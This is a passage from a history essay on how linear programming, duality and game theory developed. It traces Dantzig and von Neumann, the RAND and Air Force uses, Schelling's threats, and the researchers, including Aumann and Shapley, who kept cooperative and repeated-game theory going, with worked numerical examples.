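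Dantzig told this story more than thirty years later, but there is earlier evidence for von Neumann's contribution. Dantzig gave a rigorous proof of duality in a report he wrote for his Pentagon office on 5 January 1948. He did not publish it because he considered the result von Neumann's. Albert Tucker, whose Princeton group published the first proof, later asked why Dantzig gave von Neumann the credit, and Dantzig sent him the report.

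### The same numbers as a game

In the small zero-sum game from the start of this history, Row's payoffs are 2 and −1 in the first row, and −1 and 1 in the second. Adding 2 to every payoff turns the rows into (4, 1) and (1, 3). This raises the value of the game by 2 without changing either player's best strategy, and ensures the value is positive so that we can divide by it.

Row plays his rows with probabilities p₁ and p₂. He can guarantee an average of v if 4p₁ + p₂ ≥ v and p₁ + 3p₂ ≥ v, one condition for each of Column's choices. Dividing both conditions by v, and writing x₁ for p₁/v and x₂ for p₂/v, gives 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1. The probabilities add up to 1, so x₁ + x₂ = 1/v, and Row gets the largest v by making x₁ + x₂ as small as possible.

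This is the diet problem, so x₁ = 2/11, x₂ = 3/11 and 1/v = 5/11. The value of the altered game is therefore 11/5, and multiplying x₁ and x₂ by it gives probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5. Subtracting the added 2 gives a value of 1/5 for the original game, as before. Column's problem is the same as the shop's, so for this game the minimax theorem is a restatement of the duality theorem.

Turning a linear program into a game is harder than the reverse. Wolfowitz (1952), in *Activity analysis of production and allocation*, credits Dantzig with proving the two problems equivalent, though mathematicians were still improving the step from program to game decades later.

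### Diets, an airlift and petrol

The first large test of the simplex method was also a diet problem. The economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest way to meet a person's nutritional needs. Using a clever shortcut, he found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices, but he couldn't tell how close it was to the minimum. In the autumn of 1947, the National Bureau of Standards applied the simplex method to his data, with 9 equations and 77 unknowns. Dantzig (1990) reports in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 working days between them to find the true minimum of $39.69, which was 24 cents below Stigler's figure.

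The Air Force's showcase for linear programming was the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, which took 14 per cent of the Air Force's budget, according to Weintraub. Vahrenkamp's *Nominal Science without Data* (2019) reports that Project SCOOP built a model that found the cheapest schedule for two types of aircraft, taking account of fuel, crews and spare engines.

In 1952 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, with the refinery manager Bob Mellon, published a study of the cheapest way to blend aviation petrol. Linear programming suited the problem because the cost and the quality standards are both close to linear. A refiner knows what each ingredient costs, and many of a blend's properties are roughly averages of its ingredients' properties. Orden recalled that the major oil companies became interested at about this time, for transport and production planning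 as well as blending.

### The Chicago conference of June 1949

In January 1949 Koopmans, by then research director at Cowles, signed a contract with RAND for work on the allocation of resources. The contract paid for a conference in Chicago from 20 to 24 June, with 34 papers and about fifty participants. *Siting the New Economic Science* (Düppe and Weintraub, 2013) lists Air Force planners, Princeton mathematicians, and economists such as Kenneth Arrow, Paul Samuelson and Herbert Simon among those attending. Koopmans invited von Neumann, who did not come.

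Koopmans had seen that the dual solution of a linear program could be read as a set of prices. In the diet problem, the constraints yield prices for protein and calcium, even if no shop sells either. An entire economy could similarly be modeled as a linear program, with the prices in competitive markets as its dual solution. In the early 1950s, Arrow and Gerard Debreu, and separately Lionel McKenzie, used fixed-point theorems to prove that, under certain assumptions, a competitive economy has prices at which all its markets balance. Takami reports that all three later called the conference crucial to their work.

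Debreu, who reached the United States only that autumn, recalled that the conference encouraged economists to use the mathematics of convex sets where they had used calculus. A group of young economists thus learned some of the mathematics that had made the 1944 book hard to read, but they used it to study production and prices rather than games.

These are the memories of people whose careers went well, and they may give one meeting too much credit. Düppe and Weintraub point out that Koopmans sent the invitations only a month beforehand and had no plan to transform economics. But the conference volume confirms that economists and mathematicians were discussing the same techniques. Barna (1954), in *Activity Analysis of Production and Allocation*, thought that some of the techniques' novelty had already worn off.

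Economists kept the theory and largely left the simplex method to engineering and business schools. Dantzig helped organise a second conference in 1951, but according to Düppe and Weintraub, nobody who later became important in economics attended. When Koopmans won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975, he hesitated to accept because he thought Dantzig deserved an equal share.

### Why a refiner could use it and a general could not

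A refiner is the only decision-maker in his problem, because the ingredients do not respond to his plans. He can also read his costs off invoices, whereas nobody at RAND could look up how many fighters a bomber was worth.

Linear programming, unlike Nash equilibrium, also had an algorithm almost from the start. Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson's algorithm for finding equilibria in two-player games that need not be zero-sum did not appear until 1964, and it grew out of work on mathematical programming.

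An algorithm still needed computers to run it. In 1948 the Air Force gave the National Bureau of Standards $400,000 to develop a computer called SEAC, which in 1951 solved an Air Force problem with 48 equations and 71 variables in 18 hours. The UNIVAC that the Pentagon accepted in 1952 could handle 250 equations and 500 variables. *Evolution of Linear Programming Computing Techniques*, a 1958 article in *Management Science*, warned that linear programming would fall short of its promise without efficient computing procedures. Dantzig gives much of the credit for these procedures to William Orchard-Hays of RAND, who wrote the first commercial-grade software in 1954.

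The algorithm and the computers cannot explain the whole difference, because anyone with a table of payoffs for a zero-sum game could solve the game with the same program on the same machine. Zero-sum theory lacked users with a real conflict in which the two sides' interests were exactly opposed and somebody knew the payoffs.

A refiner could also check the result by comparing his costs before and after. Serious errors in a model tended to be easy to notice, because they produced absurd answers. In the early 1950s Dantzig wanted to lose weight, so he used RAND's computer to find the most filling diet of 1,500 calories a day from a list of more than 500 foods. He measured how filling a food was by its weight without water. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. After he removed vinegar, the next solution included 200 bouillon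 cubes a day, and the one after that included two pounds of bran. Each time, Dantzig could see that the answer was absurd and change the model. A general with a wrong payoff in his table would have received a mixed strategy that looked sensible, and he might not have discovered the mistake until he fought a war.

### What became of zero-sum theory

Erickson argues that mathematicians in the military programmes turned the theory of two-person zero-sum games into a theory of optimisation. In a passage quoted by Weintraub, "the essential mathematics of the theory survived, becoming a special case" of optimisation theory, while interest in programming overshadowed interest in games. This was ironic because von Neumann and Morgenstern had a low opinion of optimisation in economics.

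People treated linear programming as the general subject and games as a special case because the practical problems were in linear programming. Mathematically, if each problem can be converted into the other, one could just as well call linear programming a branch of game theory. Even John Williams's popular primer on games, *The Compleat Strategyst*, gained a chapter on solving games by linear programming in its 1966 edition.

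This route worked only for zero-sum games. In the earlier example of two competing firms, each firm maximises its own profit, and no single total can be maximised to find the equilibrium of every such game. The parts of game theory that economists later adopted therefore gained little from linear programming's success in industry.

### Was operations research artificial too?

At a meeting in Wisconsin in 1948, the economist Harold Hotelling responded to Dantzig's talk by saying that we all know the world is nonlinear. Von Neumann answered for a nervous Dantzig, saying that people should use the method only if their application satisfied its axioms. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right about the world, but noted that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations that planners meet.

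Von Neumann's defence works only if suitable applications exist. Vahrenkamp argues that there were hardly any for most of operations research, the mathematical study of how to run military or business operations. In his view, the mathematicians invented their data and the applications were for show. He says that nobody used the airlift model in day-to-day planning, that the petrol study had only 22 variables and needed no computer, and that the Air Force's reason for paying for it is unclear. He adds that costs often change little near the optimum, so a rule of thumb may do almost as well. The diet problem supports this last point, since Stigler's shortcut came within 1 per cent of the minimum cost.

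Vahrenkamp is not always reliable on detail. For example, he places Project SCOOP at RAND, while Dantzig and Gass both put it in the Pentagon. But Orden, who worked on the project, supports part of his case. He recalled that its main planning work used "triangular models", in which each quantity follows directly from earlier ones and there is nothing to optimise. These had about 900,000 variables. Murray Geisler, also on the project, guessed that a linear program for the Air Force's needs would have about 3,600 variables and as many inequalities, far more than the UNIVAC could handle. Gass says the UNIVAC did solve many deployment and scheduling problems, but in the early years the Air Force could not optimise on the scale it had hoped for.

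The charge is much weaker against industry. A problem with 22 variables can be real, and a refinery manager helped write the petrol study. Dantzig says commercial uses soon eclipsed the military ones, and Orden says airlines took the lead from oil companies in the mid-1980s, with models for assigning aircraft and crews. Both men had reason to be proud of the subject, and Orden, speaking at an Air Force celebration of it, gave no figures for the savings. Even so, firms that had to justify their spending are unlikely to have kept paying for linear programming for decades if it was only decorative.

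Testing on real data also exposed a gap in the mathematics. Dantzig's first proof that the simplex method must finish assumed that no more constraints than necessary meet at a corner. When more do, the method can take steps that do not improve the result, and might in principle repeat the same steps forever. Dantzig thought such a coincidence had probability zero, like four planes in space passing through one point. But his office found it in every practical problem it tested, and by 1951 he and others had worked out how to deal with it.

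## Why did RAND lose faith in game theory as a military tool?

RAND's analysts mostly stopped trying to plan wars with game theory because the only games they could solve were small ones with exactly opposed interests, and nuclear war was nothing like that. Two talks by RAND staff give the clearest accounts. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, argued in *Uncertainties in Operations Research* (1960) that game theory needed considerable development before it could become "a very practical or useful tool for aiding decision makers". His colleague Dalkey recalled in *Games and Simulations* (1964) that RAND had put a large effort into the theory early on, but that enthusiasm soon faded and work on military applications "died down to a trickle".

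Neither of them gave a date. As late as December 1956, the RAND survey *Theory of Games of Strategy* stated that "the game factor dominates" in many military problems. But it was written for an engineering journal, so it is better evidence of how RAND presented the subject to outsiders than of what its planners used. Dalkey thought the prevailing pessimism at RAND was premature, and a few mathematicians there kept solving military games throughout.

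### Nobody could fill in the payoffs

Suppose a defender can guard either a city or a bomber base, and an attacker can strike only one. The attacker destroys an unguarded target and achieves nothing against a guarded one. Both sides count the city as worth three bases. If the defender guards the city with probability q, his average loss, measured in bases, is 3(1 − q) when the attacker strikes the city and q when the attacker strikes the base. The two losses are equal at q = ¾, so guarding the city three-quarters of the time limits his average loss to ¾ of a base. If the city is worth nine bases, he should guard it nine-tenths of the time.

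The calculation is easy once the values are known, but Hitch reported that analysts rarely had an acceptable way to measure military worth. They counted physical results instead, such as the expected number of targets destroyed. By that measure, a weapon with an even chance of destroying the enemy twice over or failing completely is as good as one that always destroys the enemy once.

The defender also needs to know what the attacker wants. The attacker might care more about the base, because its bombers could retaliate. If he values the base three times as much as the city, the game is no longer zero-sum, and in its Nash equilibrium the defender guards the city only a quarter of the time. Guarding it three-quarters of the time would still limit his loss to ¾, but the attacker would then strike the base every time. American planners could only guess at Soviet values, so they could not be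 sure which target to guard more often.

### Wars that both sides can lose

Hitch pointed out that Americans valued peace very highly, so treating nuclear war as a zero-sum game meant assuming that the Russians disliked peace just as strongly. A planner who only minimised the worst damage the Russians could do would therefore overlook deterrence, which nearly everyone preferred to fighting.

Deterrence also reverses the usual advice about secrecy. A player in a zero-sum game gains nothing by revealing his choice, but a country that can retaliate after a surprise attack wants its enemy to know it can. "You don't keep your ability to retaliate a secret," Hitch said. If the Russians wrongly feared an American attack, they might strike first, so the Americans would urgently need to convince them that no attack was coming.

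Dalkey found the theory of non-zero-sum games much less satisfactory for military use. He said its solutions usually required cooperation, which seemed out of place in a war. This objection applies more to the coalitions in the 1944 book than to Nash's equilibrium, which requires no cooperation. But equilibrium reasoning could produce bleak advice, as a table in Dalkey's talk shows. Each side chooses whether to aim most of its missiles at the other's weapons or at targets such as cities. The table gives Blue's result first.

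| | Red attacks weapons | Red attacks cities |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue attacks weapons** | even, even | catastrophe, win |
| **Blue attacks cities** | win, catastrophe | catastrophe, catastrophe |

The table assumes that neither side can destroy enough of the other's weapons to save its own cities. If Red attacks weapons, Blue does better by attacking cities. If Red attacks cities, Blue suffers a catastrophe either way, so it loses nothing by attacking cities too. Red can reason the same way, and both countries are destroyed. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma. According to Dalkey, people used such tables to argue that nuclear war was irrational and therefore unlikely, but the tables gave a government no guidance on what to do if deterrence failed.

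Dalkey proposed a different payoff. Each side would care more and more about additional damage to itself as the total approached a catastrophic level, so it would give up some damage to the enemy to protect its own cities. It could also divide its missiles between the enemy's weapons and cities. This game has a much more hopeful Nash equilibrium. In his symmetrical example, each side aims 37.5 per cent of its force at the other's weapons, and neither suffers catastrophic damage. However, this result depended on numbers that nobody had measured, and Dalkey admitted that his payoff was probably a vast oversimplification of what governments want.

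### Too many strategies and too much caution

Even with agreed payoffs, realistic games were too large to solve. A defender can distribute ten identical interceptors among ten targets in 92,378 ways. If the attacker can distribute ten missiles in the same number of ways, the table of payoffs for every pair of choices has about 8.5 billion entries. By 1964 RAND had a simplified war game, STROP, that could work through a table of 160 rows and 160 columns in two minutes. At that speed the larger table would take more than a year, and even that table leaves out timing, bombers, and everything that happens after the first attack.

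STROP also made such tables smaller by discarding every strategy that another strategy beat or equalled in all circumstances. In the test runs, each side had at most six strategies left. Dalkey wanted to use a simple game of this kind to find promising plans and then test them in more detailed simulations. He did not expect game theory to handle complicated models for some time.

Where analysts could find a minimax strategy, it was often very cautious. In the small zero-sum game at the start of this history, Row plays his first strategy with probability 2/5 and wins 1/5 on average. Suppose he learns that Column always plays his first column. Row could win 2 every time by playing his first row, but if he keeps to his minimax mixture he still wins only 1/5. A commander who followed minimax would likewise have to ignore good intelligence about the enemy's habits. Hitch thought that minimax play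 in most real conflicts either wasted such opportunities or missed something more important, such as a shared interest in avoiding war.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later worked at RAND, had attacked this caution in his 1956 article "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist". The American Mathematical Society illustrates his complaint with a game in which each player writes down heads or tails. Row wins a dollar if both write heads, Column wins a dollar if both write tails, and otherwise nobody pays. Row should write heads and Column should write tails, so no money changes hands. Ellsberg complained that this reasoning lacked excitement. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, describe him as almost obsessed with the difficulty of treating uncertainty in game theory and economics. His complaint about caution has less force for a country under attack, which can't decline to play and may reasonably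 want a guaranteed minimum outcome. That guarantee had been part of the theory's appeal at RAND in the late 1940s.

### How systems analysis took over

RAND's main work became systems analysis, which compares whole weapon systems or policies by cost and effect. It began badly, with a study of strategic bombing led by Edwin Paxson, a veteran of Weaver's wartime panel. The study compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find which would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike, and it favoured large numbers of cheap, old-fashioned bombers. Hounshell reports that Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a far more advanced aircraft, hated it. The study also did not account for how little nuclear material the United States had for bombs.

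The underlying difficulty was deciding exactly what to maximise, which RAND's staff called the specification problem. It was the same as the payoff problem, except that it arose even without an opponent. A large study of air defence, finished in 1951, also failed to solve it. RAND then gave up its search for a general theory of air war and took on narrower questions, such as where to base bombers and whether missiles were better than bombers at delivering nuclear weapons. These studies were very successful, and their method spread to the Pentagon and later to social policy.

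Systems analysts succeeded partly by settling for good plans instead of looking for the best one. Hitch observed that if an analyst makes ten guesses about the future, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 per cent. He therefore thought it usually hopeless to look for the best plan. If one weapon works well in one situation and badly in another, and a second weapon does the reverse, the analyst should try to invent a third that works tolerably in both. The analyst can also look for a plan that beats the current one even in unfavourable circumstances, since people can prefer such a plan without agreeing on exact payoffs. If it is uncertain which of two missile guidance systems will work better, the analyst can recommend developing both for longer.

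The analysts kept the habit of asking how the enemy would reply, which they had taken from game theory. A bomber base near the Soviet Union, for example, shortens the bombers' flight, but it is much less attractive if the enemy can destroy them on the ground first. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann planned a chapter on "the two-sided war" for their RAND textbook, *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957). Soldiers had anticipated enemy replies long before 1944, but game theory made the question routine at RAND.

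RAND also had people act out conflicts in war games. Hitch valued these for teaching and for revealing factors that analysts had overlooked. But nobody could tell whether a result came from the situation, the players' mistakes or luck. He had also never seen a war game convincingly solve a hard problem.

### Schelling's threats

The strongest reply to the pessimists was Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is largely about conflicts where the two sides also share interests. Schelling used small tables and examples, with little formal mathematics.

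Suppose a challenger can seize a disputed territory. If the defender gives way, the challenger gains 10 and the defender loses 10. If the defender fights, each loses 100. Once the challenger has moved in, the defender loses less by giving way, so his threat to fight is hard to believe. But suppose the defender has already stationed troops in the territory, and their deaths would force his government into the war. The challenger now expects to lose 100 if he moves in, so he stays out. The defender has gained by giving up the option to give way, a move Schelling called commitment.

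This can't happen in a two-person zero-sum game, because removing a row from the table never raises the amount Row can guarantee himself. Schelling's central idea therefore belonged to the part of game theory that RAND's early military models had left out.

The defender doesn't need to make war certain, either. If seizing the territory leads to war with probability p, the challenger expects 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is negative when p is above 1/11. A 10 per cent risk is enough to deter him, and if he seizes the territory anyway, the defender faces that risk rather than certain war. Schelling called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance". The idea helps explain how a country could use nuclear weapons to deter an attack too small to justify a nuclear war.

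He extended his idea about shared expectations to limited war. Governments that cannot negotiate may still both stop at a river or refrain from using nuclear weapons, because each can expect the other to recognise such a limit. A rule against all nuclear weapons is easier to recognise than a rule against large ones.

Schelling needed game theory's concepts of strategies and payoffs, and its distinction between zero-sum and other games, to state his arguments clearly. He did not need the minimax theorem or Nash's existence proof, and he could not tell from equilibrium alone which threats people would believe. In the territory example without the troops, it is a Nash equilibrium for the challenger to stay out and the defender to plan to fight, because the defender never has to carry out his plan. Schelling had to argue separately that the threat was empty. Payoffs also do not explain why two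 armies would stop at a river. Hitch, who cited Schelling approvingly, thought the outcomes of such games depended heavily on psychological and social factors that nobody could yet describe mathematically.

Schelling had hoped to turn game theorists towards applications. In the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) concluded that he had been mistaken, because all but a few had stayed "at the mathematical frontier". He wrote that journals for policymakers made little explicit use of even the most elementary theory, apart from jargon such as "payoffs".

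### Did game theory run American nuclear strategy?

Many people believe that RAND lost faith in game theory as a military tool. Tomas Rangil (2006) complains that historians have failed to distinguish game theorists such as Nash and von Neumann from strategists such as Hitch, Albert Wohlstetter and Bernard Brodie. Both groups worked at RAND, but not everyone who worked there was a game theorist. Von Neumann advised the government on nuclear weapons, and his advice could be very influential without drawing on the minimax theorem.

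Critics at the time argued more carefully that game theory did harm, even if no general ever used it to solve a game, because it made mutual destruction look like one more outcome to evaluate. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, describes Schelling's work as moving steadily from academic theory to practical policy. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised the game theorist Anatol Rapoport for refusing to reshape a complicated political world "to fit the outline of game theory".

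The strategists' own accounts point mostly to influences other than game theory. Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, credited Brodie above anyone else with teaching people to think about survival in a nuclear world, and Zellen presents Brodie as a philosopher of war in the tradition of Clausewitz. Li (2016) describes how the strategist William Kaufmann learned systems analysis from economists at RAND and applied it to conventional forces. Kahn contributed to game theory, but Hounshell traces his belief that a country could survive a nuclear war to research on the effects of nuclear weapons on people and buildings. RAND's influential 1954 report in favour of long-range missiles depended on physics. Hydrogen bombs would be so powerful that a missile could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target.

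There is therefore little evidence that anyone used game theory to calculate American strategy. Schelling was describing published journals, and secret plans might have differed, but Dalkey, who worked on war planning at RAND, also reported few applications. The critics' claim about habits of thought is harder to dismiss. In his 1960 talk, Hitch judged game theory impractical, yet he explained deterrence by saying that the United States had to show the Russians its payoff matrix.

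## Who kept game theory going until the mid-1970s?

After RAND's planners lost interest, a few dozen mathematicians and social scientists kept game theory going, mostly at Princeton, RAND, Michigan and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They worked mainly on cooperative games and found new patrons in the Ford Foundation and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

### A small group in a few places

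When Shubik arrived at Princeton in 1949, he was one of four students in Oskar Morgenstern's graduate seminar on games. Jacob Viner, a leading economist in the department, liked to say that if game theory could not even solve chess, it could hardly help with economic life, which is more complicated. Another of Shubik's teachers failed a term paper that the journal *Econometrica* had accepted.

The mathematicians were more welcoming. Shubik names 18 students, visitors and junior staff around the mathematics department who worked on games in those years, and a few more who came later. But he thought the department had no special interest in the subject. It let people work on anything, as long as they could persuade a senior member that it was interesting.

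Robert Aumann came to game theory through a military problem. He told Hart (2005), in *An Interview with Robert Aumann*, that he wrote his doctorate at MIT on the mathematics of knots and then joined an operations research group of about ten people at Princeton. Bell Labs, which was developing a defensive missile, wanted to know how to protect a city from a squadron in which a few aircraft carried nuclear weapons and the rest were decoys. The problem reminded Aumann of the duels John Nash had described to him at MIT, so he learned some game theory. In 1956 he moved to the Hebrew University, where he stayed.

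Conferences and edited volumes kept these people in touch. In 1961 Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn chaired a conference at Princeton where the speakers included Lloyd Shapley of RAND and Henry Kissinger, the future secretary of state. In 1964 Shapley, Melvin Dresher of RAND and Albert Tucker of Princeton edited *Advances in Game Theory*, a successor to *Contributions to the Theory of Games*. It included two papers by Aumann, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The field had no journal of its own until Morgenstern founded the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 1971. By then game theorists were also meeting at Stanford's summer workshops, and in 1972 Reinhard Selten took a chair at Bielefeld in Germany.

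### The Shapley value and the core

If the players arrive one at a time, each can receive whatever his arrival adds to what those present can gain. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of arrival.

In the earlier market, the seller values an object at 10 and the two buyers value it at 20 and 30. The seller and the first buyer can therefore gain 10 together, and the seller and the second buyer can gain 20, whether or not the first buyer joins them.

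| Order of arrival | Seller | First buyer | Second buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, first, second | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Seller, second, first | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| First, seller, second | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First, second, seller | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, seller, first | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, first, seller | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 11⅔ | 1⅔ | 6⅔ |

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of his shares in each.

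He and Shubik also used the value to measure voting power. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. If they join in random order, the largest shareholder supplies the decisive votes in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others does so in one. The holder of 49 votes therefore has no more power than the holder of one. The *American Political Science Review* accepted their paper within a few months, and Shubik found his friends in political science more open to new ideas than the economists were.

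Shapley and his friends also studied the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on. In the market example, the seller and the second buyer can gain 20 without anyone else, so together they must receive the whole 20. The seller must get at least 10, or he could do better with the first buyer. The core therefore contains every sale to the second buyer at a price from 20 to 30. The Shapley value lies outside the core because it gives the first buyer 1⅔ for a trade he takes no part in.

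D. B. Gillies studied the core in his 1953 Princeton thesis. Shubik, who knew more economics than his mathematical friends, noticed that Francis Edgeworth had described essentially the same idea in 1881. Edgeworth had also considered what happens as the number of traders grows.

Suppose m labourers and n landowners with one field each can grow √(mn) tonnes of grain. One labourer and one landowner grow 1 tonne, and every way of dividing it is in the core. Two of each grow 2 tonnes. Since any labourer and any landowner can grow 1 tonne together, every labourer must get the same amount, a, and every landowner 1 − a. But two labourers and one landowner could also leave and grow √2 tonnes, about 1.41. So 2a + (1 − a) must be at least 1.41, and each labourer gets at least 0.41. By the same argument, each landowner also gets at least 0.41. With ten of each, everyone gets at least 0.48, and as the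 numbers grow, both shares approach ½, which is what competitive wages and rents would give them.

Shubik published a proof of this kind of result in 1959, for markets in which traders can transfer utility to one another. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf removed that restriction in 1963. A year later Aumann modelled a market with so many traders that no single one makes any difference, and proved that its core is exactly the set of competitive outcomes.

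Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, argues that Shubik's paper firmly established game theory in economics, but this seems too early. The paper's theorem dealt with something economists cared about, but it also gave them a reason not to use game theory. If the core of a large market contains only competitive outcomes, an economist can calculate prices in the old way and ignore the coalitions.

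### Why cooperative games came first

Von Neumann's influence was part of the reason. Shubik recalls that people at Princeton assumed von Neumann was probably right that a stable set always exists, and that Shapley and Gillies looked for a proof or a counterexample but found neither. Nash's existence theorem, by contrast, had already answered the most obvious mathematical question about noncooperative games.

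Cooperative games also suited mathematicians because they could start from a list of what each coalition can secure, instead of modeling every offer in a negotiation and what each player knew at the time.

Aumann gave another reason to take cooperative theory seriously. In 1959 he showed that the cooperative outcomes of a game correspond to equilibria when self-interested players repeat the game indefinitely. Players who expect to meet again can punish anyone who breaks an agreement, so cooperative theory's assumption of binding agreements was less artificial than it looked.

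### The Ford Foundation and a textbook

The Ford Foundation paid to bring game theorists together with psychologists and other social scientists. It also helped create the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, near Stanford, which opened in 1954. Shubik wrote most of his paper on Edgeworth there, and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa each spent a year there while writing *Games and Decisions*.

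Raiffa had read parts of the 1944 book at Michigan while working on submarine detection for a Navy project. He then moved to Columbia University, where he chaired the Behavioral Models Project, an externally funded group from several departments. In an interview with Fienberg (2008), *The Early Statistical Years*, he recalled that the group planned a series of 50-page booklets on mathematics in the social sciences but could not get anyone to submit one. He and Luce, whom the project had hired to supervise its work, decided to write the one on games themselves. After two years they had a 500-page book. They were rarely in the same place. Raiffa remembered five days together in the interview but up to seven in Raiffa (2002), *Decision Analysis*.

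Social scientists already had their own reasons to want mathematics. *Mathematizing social science in the 1950s* (1992) links the spread of game theory to Kurt Lewin's experiments with groups and to Paul Lazarsfeld's school of social research at Columbia. Luce had some training in Lewin's methods, and Lazarsfeld helped run the project that employed Luce. Weintraub describes the book that came from the project as extremely influential because it offered people in many fields a vocabulary and images for their own questions.

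Despite the book, Raiffa moved away from game theory. He went to Harvard in 1957 and turned to decision analysis, which helps one person or organisation choose under uncertainty. In 1960–61, at the Ford Foundation's request, he ran an eleven-month mathematics programme for 40 business-school professors, where he taught statistics as a guide to making decisions.

### Arms control and hidden information

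In the early 1960s Morgenstern and Kuhn founded a consulting firm called Mathematica. In 1964 it began working for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, first on inspections, where one side may be hiding something. A larger project on the Geneva disarmament talks followed in 1965. Aumann named nine people who worked on it: himself, Kuhn, Debreu, Scarf, Selten, John Harsanyi, John Mayberry, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. Four of them later won the Nobel Prize in economics.

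Aumann and Maschler noticed that the negotiators met repeatedly, and that neither side knew how many weapons the other had. A proposal could therefore reveal something the other side would use in later rounds. With Stearns, they developed a theory of repeated games in which players have private information.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two zero-sum games Row and Column will play for many rounds, and only Row learns the result. If the coin lands heads, Row wins 1 when he plays top and Column plays left. If it lands tails, he wins 1 when he plays bottom and Column plays right. Otherwise neither player wins anything.

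If they played only once, Row could play top after heads and bottom after tails, and Column could only guess. Row would win ½ on average. But over many rounds Column would work out from Row's choices how the coin fell and stop him from winning again. Row does better to ignore what he knows and choose top or bottom at random with equal probability, which wins him ¼ a round on average whatever Column does. In a long game he cannot guarantee noticeably more than that.

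If Row instead loses 1 wherever he used to win 1, he should play bottom after heads and top after tails. Column soon learns how the coin fell but can't use the knowledge, because Row never loses. Aumann summarised the theory by saying that in the long run a player can use information only to the extent that he is willing to reveal it.

The group described this work in reports between 1966 and 1968. The reports were very hard to obtain, and specialists passed around bootleg copies until MIT Press published them in 1995.

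### Peace researchers at Michigan

Some people who took up game theory in the 1950s strongly opposed the military uses RAND had developed it for. The best known was Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and pacifist. He spent 1954–55 at the Stanford center with the Quaker economist Kenneth Boulding, and both then worked at Michigan.

With the psychologist Herbert Kelman, they founded the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which first appeared in March 1957. Tomas Rangil (2006), in *The Making of a "Science of War and Peace"*, reports that Boulding started it with a grant of $4,800, and that a foundation paid for the first year of publication. The head of Michigan's political science department opposed the journal, so it began in the journalism department. About 41 per cent of the people who wrote for the first volume did so again within about twelve years. Tomas Rangil attributes this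 partly to their commitment to peace research and partly to the journal's early difficulty in finding contributors.

The founders thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory contained too little psychology and sociology to describe real conflicts. Rapoport's circle studied how people played the prisoner's dilemma, and by the early 1960s the journal strongly favoured papers related to game theory. It also published Thomas Schelling, who was more interested in military policy than the pacifists were. Schelling said that a remark of Boulding's had made his idea of focal points clear to him. Because the journal published both Schelling and the pacifists, game theory reached readers on both sides of the argument about nuclear weapons.

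### Animals that cannot calculate

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy. If nearly all of a population follows such a strategy, animals that behave differently leave fewer offspring and remain rare.

In a simplified later version of their model, two animals compete for something worth 4 offspring. Hawks fight until one suffers an injury that reduces its offspring by 10, while doves threaten but retreat if attacked. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 2 each on average.

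If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p, and a dove's is 2(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal when p is 2/5. With more hawks than that, doves leave more offspring, and with fewer, hawks do, so natural selection returns the fraction of hawks to 2/5.

A stable strategy must be a best reply to itself, so two animals that both follow it are in a Nash equilibrium. Not every equilibrium strategy is stable, because a stable strategy must also do better than any equally good reply once that reply starts to spread. Weintraub reports that Maynard Smith knew nothing of Nash's work until Peter Hammerstein, a former student of Selten's, joined his group at Sussex in the 1970s and told him about it. The idea of a stable strategy resembles the learning interpretation of equilibrium that Nash had left out of his published paper.

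Biologists, working outside the military's patronage network, thus gave equilibrium a use that did not depend on rational players. But their work began too late to explain how game theory survived the 1960s.

### Posts, money and mathematical taste

Permanent posts probably mattered most. The arms control reports ended in 1968, but the mathematically deepest work on repeated games with hidden information began in the early 1970s, in Israel and at CORE, a research centre in Belgium. Aumann's students, and later their students, did most of it. Kreps and Petrosyan list thirteen students of his by 2017. The contract had brought the researchers together and given them the problem, but a professor with students kept the work going after the money stopped. The project at Columbia produced a much more widely read book, but Luce had no post in a department there and Raiffa left.

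The game theory community never lost all its outside funding, so nobody can say whether it would have survived without any. The funding did not have to be generous. In 1960 IBM offered Aumann $14,000 a year, but he accepted Morgenstern's offer of $7,000 for a sabbatical at Princeton, where his fellow researchers that year included Selten. Because the field had several patrons, it could also survive the loss of one, as long as the others still wanted something from it.

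People like Aumann stayed partly because they enjoyed the mathematics, but their taste for difficult problems could lead them to neglect important results that were easy to prove. By the late 1950s Aumann knew what game theorists now call the Folk Theorem. If players repeat a game indefinitely and care enough about the future, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more than the others could hold him to. Because the proof is easy, Aumann published a harder result instead. He later said that the easy one was more important and that he had been too young to realize this.

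## Which technical advances made the theory usable?

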